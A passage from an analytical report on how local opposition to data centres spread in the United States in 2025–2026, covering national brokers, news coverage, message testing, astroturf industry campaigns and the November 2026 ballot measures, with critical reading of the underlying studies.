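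Ready-made policy is a more substantial link. *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (Brennan and Finn, 2025), published for the AI Now Institute, sets out recommended measures for local and state governments, with sample language and examples from places that have already acted. Brennan and Finn consulted dozens of community groups, organisers and experts before setting out these measures. The institute recommends moratoria of at least 180 days, and its examples include a 180-day pause in Coweta County, Georgia, and a six-month one in Prince George's County, Maryland. It also invites organisers and officials to contact it for policy support.

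Local Progress (2026), a network of progressive local elected officials, then adapted the toolkit into a memo for its members. This is a documented case of material reaching sitting councillors from community groups through two national organisations. The advice can change as it is passed on. *Data Centers Local Powers* (2026), an April guide from Local Progress, tells officials to start by pushing for a ban where the law and local politics allow it, and to treat a moratorium as a way to buy time.

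It is much harder to show that a council acted because of this material. Even a 180-day pause is weak evidence, since the toolkit uses Coweta County's 180-day pause as an example. The toolkit can also only shorten the work for people who already want a restriction, so a good draft doesn't help a town attorney whose council opposes one.

Brokers also introduce organisers to each other. MediaJustice, a national group that campaigns on race and technology, brought organisers from South Memphis, Tucson and the Texas Panhandle to an event in New York. By its own count, their campaigns had stopped or stalled $3.7 billion in projects. They described quite different fights. The Tucson speaker talked about water in a desert, the Texan about ranchers and farmers who had lost government support, and the director of Memphis Community Against Pollution about clean air and democratic control. According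 to AI Now Institute's *AI Now Hosts Report Launch and Organizer Panel*, speakers at the toolkit's launch covered state politics in Georgia and Tucson's campaign for a water ordinance, and a former Raleigh councillor explained what local officials could do. Residents facing their first hearing could learn from these speakers which arguments had worked and whom to call.

The network behind these efforts is fairly small. AI Now Institute's *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy* credits Jim Walsh, the Food & Water Watch policy director who also spoke to reporters about the December letter. It also thanks the members of a national Data Center Working Group and the participants in an organisers' training that MediaJustice ran in Memphis with Memphis Community Against Pollution. The letter, the toolkit and the New York event therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence that a movement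 is growing in several places at once. But a few people who know each other can pass on a lesson from Memphis to Tucson within a day.

### From panel discussions to a vote in Seattle

Seattle is one of the better-documented cases of organisers preparing before a fight began. In the autumn of 2025, when nobody had publicly announced a large data centre in the city, the climate group 350 Seattle held a series of panels on data centres and the AI industry with Seattle Troublemakers and the city's Democratic Socialists of America. According to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center backlash that's uniting America*, the organisers at first wanted to find ways to help towns in Central Washington that already faced proposals.

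In April 2026 news broke that four companies were seeking permits for at least five large data centres in Seattle itself. Ben Jones of 350 Seattle said the data centres would use a third as much energy as the city. The groups turned to the people they had met through the panels, and the campaign produced over 96,000 emails to the council. Within weeks officials were drafting a moratorium, and on 9 June the council unanimously passed one lasting a year. The same day, activists announced a statewide coalition that planned to bring data centre bills to the next legislative session.

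The panels linked people who were interested in the subject but had no shared campaign, which probably saved weeks when the news came. It is unclear whether the three host groups had worked together before, so an existing coalition may explain some of this. The council might also have acted without the panels, since Miklian found the same pattern of a pause soon after an announcement across the country, including in places with no such preparation. Most of the detail comes from the organisers, who naturally see their own work as decisive.

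A case from Utah suggests that the preparation may have mattered. On a Saturday in late April, Deeda Seed of the Center for Biological Diversity learned that Box Elder County would vote on the Stratos data centre two days later. She and other activists called their contacts, and about 180 people turned up. The county postponed the vote by a week, and some 1,100 people came to the second meeting, but the commissioners approved the project. On 10 June they adopted a six-month moratorium, too late to affect Stratos. The activists had mobilised quickly, but the developer's application was already before the commissioners, some of whom said the law gave them no choice. These are only two cases, and a conservative county in Utah differs from Seattle in other ways besides timing.

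### Critics of AI and the local campaigns

Some of the organisations that connect these campaigns focus mainly on AI. The AI Now Institute is the clearest example, and it objects mostly to the power of large technology companies and the burdens they impose on others. MediaJustice hopes that every community fighting a data centre will join a bloc that can defeat the whole industry. It opposes treating a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises money or services to the area, as a fallback. Many residents want less than this, and some would accept a data centre that was quieter, paid for its own power lines or stood further from their homes. A campaign that includes both these residents and people who want to defeat the industry may split once the developer makes a decent offer.

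AI-safety groups have a different aim. PauseAI, for instance, wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show they are safe. It would gain little from a refusal that moved a project to the next county, though residents might count that as a win. Truthout's report on the December letter and Waging Nonviolence's account of Seattle and the national coalition name no AI-safety group among the organisers. The coalition's prominent members are environmental, health and progressive political groups such as GreenLatinos, Third Act and Physicians for Social Responsibility. The coalition has 500 member organisations, so some safety campaigners may well be involved, and individuals can belong to both movements. One of the Seattle organisers is a machine learning researcher, but he spoke to reporters about transparency, energy, water and community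 benefits.

The documented links are mainly between local campaigns and critics of the technology industry. The proposed federal moratorium, which would last until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, combines the two agendas. At a county hearing the agendas can remain separate, because someone who fears unemployment and someone who fears generator noise can vote for the same pause.

### Do restrictions follow shared groups?

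Miklian tested whether counties with the same opposition group tend to act one after another. He used a tracker to find counties where the same group had appeared, then counted how often the others adopted a first restriction in the three months after one of them did. Neighbouring counties did so in 5 of 54 county-months (9%), and counties that shared no border did so in 14 of 202 (7%). The rate across all counties was about one in 900 (0.1%).

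Some of these counties would have acted close together in the 2026 surge anyway, which could explain part of the large gap between monthly rates of 9% and 7% and the 0.1% rate. Miklian therefore compared counties within the same state and month, and adjusted for their own projects and for earlier restrictions in neighbouring counties.

| Connected county | First restrictions | Raw monthly rate | Estimated increase, percentage points a month | 95% interval |
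|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour with a shared group | 5 in 54 county-months | 9.3% | 5.8 | −1.2 to 12.7 |
| Shared group, no common border | 14 in 202 county-months | 6.9% | 1.4 | −0.2 to 3.0 |

Roughly four-fifths of the gap disappears for the counties without a common border. Both intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with no effect and with a large one. The estimate for neighbours depends on five restrictions. In the abstract, Miklian writes of a "strong proximity spillover effect", which is more than this test can support. In the body of the paper he calls the test inconclusive, which is the better description.

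The records of which groups were active where are also unreliable, as few held up when Miklian checked a sample. Random errors would tend to hide a real effect. But if the tracker's compilers were inclined to name a well-known group wherever a fight attracted attention, the errors would make an effect appear where there was none.

Even with perfect records, it would be unclear whether national groups bring about local restrictions or go where restrictions are already likely. These groups have few staff and choose where to send them. MediaJustice says it supports "emergent, winnable fights", which is a sensible strategy but makes its influence very hard to measure. If organisers go to counties where the council already leans towards a pause, restrictions will appear there even if the organisers contribute nothing. Arnold and colleagues faced the same difficulty with fracking. A fairer test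 might compare towns that asked a national group for support and received it with towns that asked when the group had nobody to send, but national groups would have to share their records of these requests.

### Connectors on the developers' side

Developers also have brokers, who usually start work earlier than those connecting opposition groups. Site-selection consultants compare possible locations for a company and help it negotiate with officials over land, infrastructure and tax breaks. These talks are usually confidential, so a consultant may be dealing with several counties at once without any of them knowing about the others, and only the company can compare offers. Opposition groups share some of this information by telling residents of one county what a developer promised in another.

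The industry's public campaigns came later. Jackson and Totoni (2026) report in *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* that a group called Virginia Connects spent roughly $700,000 in its 2024 fiscal year on mailers, text messages and other outreach promoting data centres. The group's tax filing lists Josh Levi, the head of the Data Center Coalition, an industry lobbying group, as its principal officer. Similarly named groups then appeared in Texas, Indiana, Pennsylvania, Ohio, Georgia and Oregon. Several had near-identical websites with the same Google advertising account number. Levi told Jackson and Totoni that the umbrella organisation, America Connects, represents a range of businesses connected with data centres and aims to educate communities about the benefits of data centres.

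Other campaigns have been less open about who is behind them. In New Mexico, the group Elevate New Mexico sent mailers promoting Project Jupiter, a data centre that OpenAI and Oracle are developing. The young woman pictured on the mailers was a stock-photo model, and the group's postal address was in Virginia. In April 2026 the state's ethics commission sued to make the group register as a lobbyist. In Missouri, a county executive quoted in an advertisement by the group MODATA said he knew nothing about the organisation. MODATA's spokesman described it as a broad coalition of businesses, utilities, labour organisations and developers, but its website does not list the members.

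These campaigns also connect separate places by carrying messages, staff and money from one state to the next. They do not appear to have changed many minds. Opposition in Annenberg's surveys rose while several of the campaigns were running. It might have risen faster without them, but a Pennsylvania activist who had seen the advertisements doubted that they influenced anyone except perhaps politicians. Politicians may be the most important audience, since New York's successful supporters of fracking also worked through local insiders.

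Information about local opposition also circulates within the industry. Activists quote Data Center Watch's totals of blocked and delayed projects, which can also alert investors to risk. Data Center Watch recruits through 10a Labs, a company that says it collects intelligence for AI firms and other large American companies. The job advertisement describes research into political risks from local opposition.

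### The charge of outside agitation

Some supporters of data centres argue that Chinese influence operations and propaganda are behind the opposition. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) replies that this overlooks genuine worries about electricity rates, water and the environment. Hundreds of local groups have formed in rural, suburban and urban areas, and they cross party lines. This is a good answer to the claim that the opposition is fake, but it doesn't show whether foreign accounts spread or exaggerate real complaints online. Finding that out would require analysing the accounts. Still, an online campaign is unlikely to explain packed county hearings or the opposition that Gallup found in both parties.

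The charge is more plausible when made against American organisations. National groups do supply drafts, speakers and publicity, and MediaJustice's agenda goes well beyond any one town's zoning code. But outside help doesn't mean that outsiders created the grievance. Most of the students who held sit-ins in 1960 started them on their own and accepted help afterwards, yet opponents still called them the tools of "outside agitators".

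Accounts of who started a campaign need to be read with some care. Andrews and Biggs point out that local protesters had a strong incentive to deny outside influence, and that once the sit-ins had succeeded, national leaders had an equally strong incentive to exaggerate their own part. Data centre campaigners face the same incentives. Michél Legendre of the Dogwood Alliance, which defends southern forests, told Waging Nonviolence that the scale and speed of the proposals had caught many organisations unprepared, and that communities had had to do the first organising themselves. His account is more persuasive than most because an organisation like his had good reason to claim more of the credit.

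## News coverage and public visibility

News coverage can spread opposition between places with no personal ties, including towns that no national organisation has ever visited. It can affect a data centre dispute in several ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Residents may learn about a project while the council can still refuse it, or learn that people elsewhere have fought a project and won. Officials may feel safer voting for a moratorium after reading that councillors in another county did so and kept their seats.

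### Quiet politics

Developers have good reason to avoid publicity. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) that companies have more influence over political decisions when the public pays little attention. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong essay by a technology founder, suggests that this is because the lobbyists, advertising and access that money buys work best while an issue is technical and obscure. Once voters care about it, a politician has more to lose by siding with the company.

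Culpepper's idea, which Miklian applies to data centres, helps to explain why confidentiality agreements matter so much. They keep a project quiet while officials are making promises that they will later have to defend. If a newspaper reports a tax deal before the vote, residents can argue against it, but afterwards they can only hold the councillors to account.

Landowners who leased their land to gas companies for fracking also generally signed NDAs. *No Fracking Way!* (Vasi, Walker and colleagues, 2015) found slightly fewer anti-fracking events in cities with many wells nearby, after allowing for other differences. The NDAs may be part of the reason, though many of these landowners were also earning money from the gas.

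Secrecy can also backfire. In Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people, officials kept Meta's name out of the public record during two years of negotiations with the company. According to Waging Nonviolence, residents objected to both the secrecy and the size of the project, a 200-megawatt data centre on 410 acres of farmland. The council approved it in December 2021. Within months, local elections had given a majority to a party that opposed the data centre, and the Dutch Senate had blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed. Meta gave up the project in July 2022.

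### Hearing about a project in time

If a lack of publicity helps developers, residents should do better where projects get more news coverage. Miklian tested part of this idea on 191 counties whose first recorded project appeared between January 2025 and August 2026. He searched for local or regional news reports that identified the project and were published in the month it entered his records or the six months before. He found such reports in 60% of counties with at least three news outlets and 40% of counties with fewer.

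In 15 counties, reporters also gave the date of a coming hearing, vote or public meeting, and residents attended, asked questions or spoke in 11 of those counties. The median notice was 12 days, which is enough time to gather a large crowd but barely enough to find a lawyer and read a study of the local grid.

Early protest was also more common in counties with early coverage. By the month of the announcement, Miklian's sources recorded some action by citizens in 22 of 95 counties with coverage (23%) and 9 of 96 without it (9%). The gap is large, but it is unclear whether reporters alerted residents or residents organised first and attracted reporters. The trackers are also more likely to miss protests in counties with few journalists, which would widen the gap even if coverage had no effect.

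Early coverage made little visible difference to whether counties later adopted restrictions. For five months after the announcement month, Miklian followed the counties that had not yet adopted any. Of the 82 counties with coverage, 11 adopted a restriction, compared with 10 of the 82 without it.

In these results, residents of counties with more outlets had a better chance of reading about a project early, though such counties probably also have more people, planners and civic groups. The results do not show that coverage leads to restrictions, but they do not rule it out either, because with 82 counties in each group the true difference could be roughly ten percentage points in either direction. Miklian goes further in his abstract, suggesting that access to local media triggers "more successful resistance". He is more careful in his discussion, where he says that early reporting shows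 where residents had a chance to take part, whichever policy they favoured.

Early coverage might also matter without changing the number of restrictions. Residents can learn about a project from neighbours, social media or a legal notice, so those in counties without early coverage may have caught up after five months. And a moratorium often exempts applications already under way, as Birmingham's did. The main benefit of early news may be a better chance of influencing the project itself, which a count of restrictions would miss.

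### Hearing that other places have acted

The best evidence that news can spread a tactic from one place to another comes from the sit-ins of 1960. To test whether protest followed newspapers, Andrews and Biggs used circulation figures to work out which papers reached which cities. The two main Charlotte papers, for example, circulated in more than a dozen other cities in North and South Carolina, up to 112 miles away. After students began a sit-in in a newspaper's home city, the chance that one would begin in another city where the paper circulated nearly tripled over the next three days. The estimate is imprecise, and the true increase could be anywhere from about a quarter to more than sixfold.

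Andrews and Biggs read four large southern newspapers for every day of the ten weeks. The papers were most likely to report nearby sit-ins less than a week old, and these also had the most effect on other cities. A sit-in ten miles away nearly quadrupled a city's daily chance of having one, even where the two cities shared no newspaper. One a hundred miles away raised it by about a third, and one 500 miles away had no effect.

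News coverage could help sit-ins spread even when the newspapers opposed them. White southern papers invariably opposed the tactic, and so did the *Atlanta Daily World*, a Black newspaper. Yet Lonnie King, a student at Morehouse College, showed a *Daily World* article about Greensboro to his fellow student Julian Bond before the two led the sit-ins in Atlanta. Awareness alone was seldom enough, however. Students in Birmingham waited more than six weeks, despite encouragement from civil rights leaders, probably because protest there was much more dangerous.

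The students also acted before they knew whether sit-ins worked. By mid-April 1960, when Andrews and Biggs ended their study, merchants in only one city, Galveston, had agreed to serve Black customers. News that people elsewhere were hopeful enough to try sit-ins was sufficient to prompt more of them. If data centre opponents respond in the same way, reports of packed hearings and new moratoria could encourage other towns long before anyone knows whether the moratoria stop projects.

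#### Gasland and the fracking bans

Josh Fox's film *Gasland* (2010), which showed people who lived near gas wells setting fire to their tap water, drew attention to fracking but did little to spread the idea of a ban through the press. Vasi and colleagues found that internet searches, Twitter messages and newspaper articles about fracking increased after HBO broadcast the film in June 2010 and again after its Oscar nomination early the next year. More than half of the newspaper articles that mentioned fracking in June 2010 also mentioned the film. But newspapers did not devote a larger share of their fracking coverage to water pollution or bans.

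Local screenings provided a better test because they happened in particular places on particular days. The study tracked 3,322 cities in New York, Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia daily from July 2010 to May 2013, using Fox's list of screenings and an activist website's calendar of anti-fracking events. In the two months after a nearby screening, a city's rate of anti-fracking events was about 45% higher than it would otherwise have been. Over four months the increase was about 19%, and after that it faded. Cities with more anti-fracking events were more likely to pass a ban or moratorium, as were cities close to others that had already passed one.

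Activists chose where to show the film, and they may have chosen places where people were already worried. Vasi and colleagues checked this by comparing similar cities with and without screenings, and still found an effect on events over the following two months. Their evidence is weaker for the conclusion that screenings led to bans only by mobilising people. When they took local events into account, the estimated direct effect of a screening fell by only about a fifth, although this was enough for it to miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some councillors may have changed their minds simply by watching the film, and in a few cities councillors organised the screenings themselves.

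#### Linn County and Waterloo

Nothing in the data centre dispute has yet had an effect like *Gasland*'s, so researchers have to look for the influence of ordinary news reports. In July 2026 Iowa Public Radio reported that Linn County had paused new data centre applications. Seven weeks later the Waterloo city council, in Black Hawk County, also adopted a pause. The two counties do not border each other, but the station covers both.

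Waterloo did not necessarily copy Linn County. Miklian writes that Waterloo had promised a developer tax incentives and a site priced at one dollar, and that residents called for the pause once they found out. The deal could have angered them even if Linn County had done nothing. Residents may have learned what to ask for from the report from Linn County, or it may have persuaded councillors that a pause was reasonable. But by that summer hundreds of other places had adopted restrictions, and residents could easily have found examples online. A recording of a Waterloo meeting in which someone cited Linn County would help to settle whether its example influenced the pause.

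The Waterloo case also shows how late news can limit opposition. Residents learned of the city's offer only after the city had made it, so they could not argue against making it.

Miklian looked at nine pairs of counties like this one and also ran a statistical test. Among counties that shared a news website with a recent adopter but not a border, 9 of 280 county-months ended in a first restriction, or 3.2%, far above the national rate of about 0.1%. Most of the gap disappeared after the adjustments he also made for shared opposition groups. The remaining increase was 0.88 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.90 to 2.67. The effect may be too small for these data to detect, it may be absent, or a shared news website may be a poor measure of exposure to news. A newspaper's circulation area was a fair guide to the news that reached a student in 1960, but a resident in 2026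 can read about a moratorium in any state within minutes.

### Running totals of blocked projects

Residents also read about the movement as a whole. Data Center Watch estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of data centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025. The figure appears in *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction*, an article by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, and in the first lines of *The Infrastructure Divide*, a study by engineers and computer scientists. The LessWrong essay cites totals of $156 billion for 2025 and $130 billion for the first quarter of 2026 as evidence that an organised public could also win safeguards on AI.

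Repeating these totals so often may encourage the opposition they measure. A resident who has never been to a council meeting may go to one after reading that people like her have stopped billions of dollars of construction. She may also overestimate her chances, because the totals include projects that were only delayed and leave out those that went ahead. Investors and developers who see the same totals may avoid places that seem likely to resist, which would make resistance more effective.

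Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens. A survey experiment could do so by showing the total to a randomly chosen half of the participants and asking everyone whether they would attend a hearing. Comparing the weeks before and after a new total comes out would not reveal much, because other news about data centres appears in the same weeks.

The evidence on how publicity affects officials is thinner still. Studies of policy diffusion that Miklian cites have found that governments watch how a policy is received elsewhere as well as how well it works. A nervous councillor in another city could cite a report of Birmingham's unanimous vote for a pause to show colleagues that nobody on that council had thought it too risky. But the clearest examples of officials changing course involve their own residents. Boulder City, Nevada, postponed a hearing on an 88.5-acre data centre after people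 protested and spoke against it at a public input session. Councillors who saw this on the news may have drawn a lesson from it, but only interviews could establish that.

### What people notice and what makes them act

*The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, November 2026) examines 798 Reddit posts about data centres and more than 100,000 comments, the latest from January 2026. A language model labelled each post as for, against or neither, and the researchers checked 300 of the labels by hand. The model classed 31% of posts as against data centres, 12% as for and 57% as neither. Posts against data centres attracted 8.5 times as many comments as posts in favour. The share of positive votes was about the same for both, so posts in favour were mostly ignored rather than voted down.

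Posts against data centres fell into four groups. The largest (43%) was about water and electricity, and the second (34%) was about secrecy and disputed approvals. Secrecy therefore seems to be a grievance in itself, as it was in Zeewolde. The leading phrases in the posts that drew the most attention came from three national stories rather than any single town's zoning: Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause on new data centres, a planned Wyoming data centre that would use five times as much power as the state's residents, and a remark by IBM's chief executive that spending on AI infrastructure would not pay off. Technical arguments about cooling and power plants appeared mostly in the comments.

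This fits the idea that national news sets the subject and local people supply the details, but the study counted some neutral posts as opposition. Its model was instructed to label any post that reported the rejection of a data centre as "against", even if the user had only shared a neutral news story about a council vote. As rejections became more common, the number of "against" posts would have risen even if nobody's opinion had changed. The label for supporters was also unreliable, since only 12 of the 96 posts in favour were clear enough to group by theme. The posts predate most of the restrictions adopted in 2026, so they cannot show how people reacted to them.

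Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tested which arguments about AI make people willing to act. In March 2026 it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, with 11 arguments in all, and then measured their willingness to act. According to the Lab's account in Waging Nonviolence, environmental harm was the most effective argument and human extinction the least. The LessWrong essay gives scores of 100 for the environment, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. These scores only compare the arguments with one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

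The trial suggests that a news story about a data centre's water use may prompt more people to act than one about the long-term dangers of AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) describes an earlier message test with 1,063 respondents, in which extinction also ranked last. Jobs and children were the most effective subjects in that test, so the high rank of environmental harm is less certain than the low rank of extinction. The two tests may have used different wording and alternatives.

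The Lab also reports that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action. The trial assigned arguments at random but not emotions, so people who were already inclined to act may have been angrier. The result also comes from Britain. The Lab's request for funding, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, had included an American experiment, but the LessWrong essay says no representative study of this kind exists for the United States. The Lab also has a stake in the result, since its article in Waging Nonviolence encourages readers to fight data centres and asks foundations to fund the campaigns.

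The essay supports the trial with a real-world comparison. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is not quite fair, because signing a petition takes a minute and attending a protest can take a day. Unlike an argument about extinction, a campaign against a local building also has a clear target and a date for the vote.

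### The attacks of spring 2026

Two violent incidents also drew attention. According to *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction*, a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and less than an hour later threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. According to a federal affidavit, he had written about the risk AI poses to humanity, so the attack has no clear link to data centres. In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 shots at the home of a city councillor who had supported a $500 million data centre, and a note under the doormat read "no data centers".

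The article presents both attacks as responses to data centres. Coverage like this could make a peaceful local campaign look more dangerous than it is, and it links residents worried about noise with a man worried about human survival.

No one knows whether the attacks changed public support. Opposition to nearby data centres rose between Annenberg's two surveys, one taken before that spring and one after, so any loss of sympathy was too small to reverse the trend. Opposition might have risen further without the attacks, though, and people can oppose a data centre while thinking worse of the campaign against it. The effect on officials is even harder to measure. A councillor who is afraid for her family might vote for a pause, or against one to avoid rewarding threats, and her reason would not be clear from the voting record.

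## Political openings: elections, hearings and allies in office

Residents who are angry, well organised and quick to hear the news can still lose because officials can decide against them, as happened with the Stratos project in Utah. Sociologists use the term political opportunity for the features of a political system at a given time that make collective action more likely to start or succeed. In a data centre dispute, these might include a compulsory hearing, a state law that lets residents force a referendum, or a council election only a month away.

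### What counts as an opening

In *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (1973), the political scientist Peter Eisinger compared protests against local institutions and officials in 43 cities. He found that protest was most common where governments were partly open to outsiders and partly closed. People have little need to protest if officials already listen, and see little point if officials never do.

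Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) applied the idea to the anti-nuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Kitschelt distinguished a political system's openness to outsiders' demands from the government's ability to carry out its policies. The French state kept opponents out and built its reactors. In the United States, where the government struggled to impose an energy policy, opponents used licensing hearings and lawsuits to delay many plants, but they did not win a national decision against nuclear power.

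Later scholars, including Tarrow, divided political opportunity into parts that researchers can observe. These include whether procedures are open to outsiders, whether elites (the officials and business interests that usually run a place) disagree with each other, whether opponents have allies in office, and whether voters' party loyalties are loose enough that politicians on both sides compete for their votes.

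Jeff Goodwin and James Jasper objected in 1999 that scholars could stretch the concept of political opportunity to explain anything, finding an opening after a protest succeeds and concluding that there was none after one fails. Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone (2003) responded to similar complaints in *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997* by choosing their measures first and testing them against yearly counts of protest. They found more protest in periods of divided government, when one party did not control both the presidency and Congress. Meyer and Minkoff (2004) showed in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, however, that results depend on how broadly researchers define opportunity and what they use it to explain.

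A fair use of the idea therefore has to state beforehand what would count against it. For data centres, the tests could look like this:

| Part | Where to look | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Open procedures | Hearings, referendums and courts that residents can use | Places with these routes restrict data centres no more often than similar places without them |
| Divided elites | Officials at odds with landowners, developers or each other | Restrictions are just as common where all these groups stand to gain |
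| Allies in office | Opponents who win seats | Projects and restrictions go the same way after opponents win as before |
| Unstable loyalties | Voters who cross party lines | Votes on data centres follow party lines as closely as other votes do |

Some of the critics whom Jenkins and colleagues answer argue that people mobilise when their situation gets worse, as well as when the political system opens up. A proposed hyperscale data centre poses this kind of threat, so a burst of activity after an announcement does not by itself show that the political system has opened up.

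### Hearings and petitions

A hearing gives opponents a set time and place to address officials who have to vote in public, but it favours people who can attend. Miklian cites housing research which found that homeowners with free time and property at stake have disproportionate influence over land-use decisions. Tenants who work evenings may share their views on a data centre but never appear in the hearing record.

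A referendum reaches far more people, but residents first have to get the question onto the ballot. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, only 23 states allow citizens to initiate measures. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes several cases in which local rules added further obstacles. Opponents in Wilmington, Ohio, needed 1,122 signatures, equal to 35% of the city's turnout in the last governor's election, and filed 1,529. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 they needed. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected a petition because it lacked legal descriptions of the land.

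Councils can also avoid a referendum by giving way to petitioners. Residents of Mason, Michigan, petitioned against a data centre ordinance that they thought too weak, and the council repealed it by four votes to two. The mayor explained that waiting for a referendum would have suspended the ordinance for five months, whereas the council could pass a new one at its next meeting.

Blocking a referendum does not always end a dispute. In March 2026 the council of Independence, Missouri, voted 5–2 for more than $6 billion in tax breaks for a data centre built by Nebius. Opponents petitioned for a referendum, but a judge ruled that the ordinance was not subject to one. Two politicians who had backed the deal then lost elections, one for the council and one for mayor. In a special election later that year, 68% of voters chose to remove a third, councillor John Perkins, according to Tom's Hardware's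 *Almost 70% of voters in Missouri city vote to recall council member* (2026).

### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres on all 42 of the relevant ballot questions that Miklian identified. The questions appeared in 39 places across eight states, with four on the same ballot in Wilmington. The share of the vote against data centres ranged from 60.1% to 88.3%, with a median of 77.2%. Thirty-two questions were binding and ten were advisory.

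Voters approved all 26 binding bans, pauses and conditions on developers. They rejected all six binding questions that would have let a project or an agreement go ahead, including the four Wilmington rezonings for a $6 billion data centre. They also rejected seven advisory questions on which a yes vote meant support for development. People unsure about a ballot question often vote no, but that cannot explain why voters approved the restrictions.

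The results did not follow party lines. Miklian matched 38 of the places with their 2024 presidential vote, and 29 had voted Republican. In Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77.0% of the two-party vote, 79.7% voted against data centres. In Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 64.7%, 82.4% did. This does not show that anyone changed party over the issue, since a Republican can vote for a local ban and for every Republican on the same ballot.

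Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, counted 41 local measures that day, and data centres lost 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, where the measure would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects of all kinds. Miklian's list leaves Harwood out because it covers only questions specifically about data centres, and it includes two restrictive measures that Ballotpedia's does not. Data centres had also lost all six votes that Ballotpedia recorded earlier in the year, which brought their losses to 46 of 47 by 13 November (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

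That total is already out of date. On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, authorised up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre that the company Serverfarm is building there (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Opponents had gathered 425 signatures against each of the two bond ordinances. Adding the results for both ordinances brings the year's count to 46 of 49.

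In both Harwood and Clarksville, construction had begun before anyone voted. Harwood's residents learned of Applied Digital's project about three weeks before work started in September 2025, and the mayor had already signed an NDA, according to *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Harwood voted 14 months after work started, and 325 of the 430 people who took part opposed the new rules. Neither town's vote would have stopped the project directly, and some people may have seen little point in obstructing a building that was already going up, though two cases cannot establish this. Mandan, also in North Dakota, offers a useful comparison because the developer there, Stark Power, has not started building. It votes on 15 December on a ban on projects of 25 megawatts or more.

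#### Where people get to vote

The places that held these votes are not a random sample of American towns. Most had an active dispute, a group able to collect signatures, and a state law that allowed a vote. A town that welcomes its data centre has no reason to petition against it. Ohio accounted for 21 of the 41 measures and Illinois for seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Counting by measure also gives a village the same weight as a city.

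The places that voted may still resemble the rest of the country more than one would expect. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres, not far below the median result in the November votes. So the choice of places probably widened the winning margins somewhat but did not create the majorities. It matters more for explaining why opponents won every vote, because a random set of 42 towns would probably have included a few where a popular project or a large tax payment won over most voters.

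The measures were also linked. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) reports that the campaign Conserve Ohio helped local leaders draft ballot language in many of the places that voted. At least four Ohio towns adopted a limit of 25 megawatts, the same figure that campaigners had used in a proposed statewide ban in March. This is stronger evidence of brokerage than the shared 180-day pauses, because the organisation that helped with the wording is known.

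### Officials and the growth machine

The sociologist Harvey Molotch's *The City as a Growth Machine* (1976) offers an explanation for why so many councils approve data centres even if most residents oppose them. Molotch argued that landowners, developers and allied officials form a lasting coalition because they all gain when land is used more intensively. The gains go to a few people, so they have good reason to stay involved, while everyone else shares the burdens. In Prineville, Oregon, city leaders had set aside land for economic development decades before Facebook built a data centre there.

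Growth can also pay for things that ordinary residents want. By 2023 data centres supplied 30% of the general fund revenue of Loudoun County, Virginia, and the county had cut its tax rate on homes considerably, according to WTVR's *Backlash to data centers prompts political upset in northern Virginia* (2023). Officials in neighbouring Prince William County wanted the same.

Data centres strain this coalition because they offer less to the people who usually support growth. A factory brings workers who rent homes and buy lunch, while a data centre of the same size has few permanent staff. This may affect whether opponents win. A study of fracking in New York, cited by Miklian, found that residents were more likely to win a ban in towns where few landowners stood to earn money from gas leases.

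Companies also lose some of their usual bargaining power. A company can extract tax breaks from officials who want its investment by threatening to build elsewhere, but Miklian points out that the threat means little to officials who want the project gone. One election can therefore make a council much harder to bargain with, even if the company's offer has not changed.

Some councils have split over data centres. In October the Memphis council tied 6–6 on an 18-month pause, then passed a 135-day one by 7–5 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). But Birmingham, Seattle and Edmond, Oklahoma, voted unanimously for pauses or extensions, so a pause can pass without a divided council. The more important split is often between levels of government. In 2023 Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, announced a $35 billion plan with Amazon while voters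 in Prince William were turning against data centres. Boise's mayor said she was acting because Idaho had no statewide moratorium.

### Politicians who lost their seats

In 2022 the board of supervisors in Prince William County, Virginia, led by the Democrat Ann Wheeler, approved a plan to open more than 2,000 acres of farmland beside the Manassas Civil War battlefield to data centres. The project, called the Prince William Digital Gateway, would have had 37 buildings and used up to nine gigawatts of power. In the Democratic primary of June 2023, Deshundra Jefferson, a newcomer who opposed the plan, beat Wheeler with 52% of the vote, according to the Virginia Department of Elections' *Ann B. Wheeler* page.

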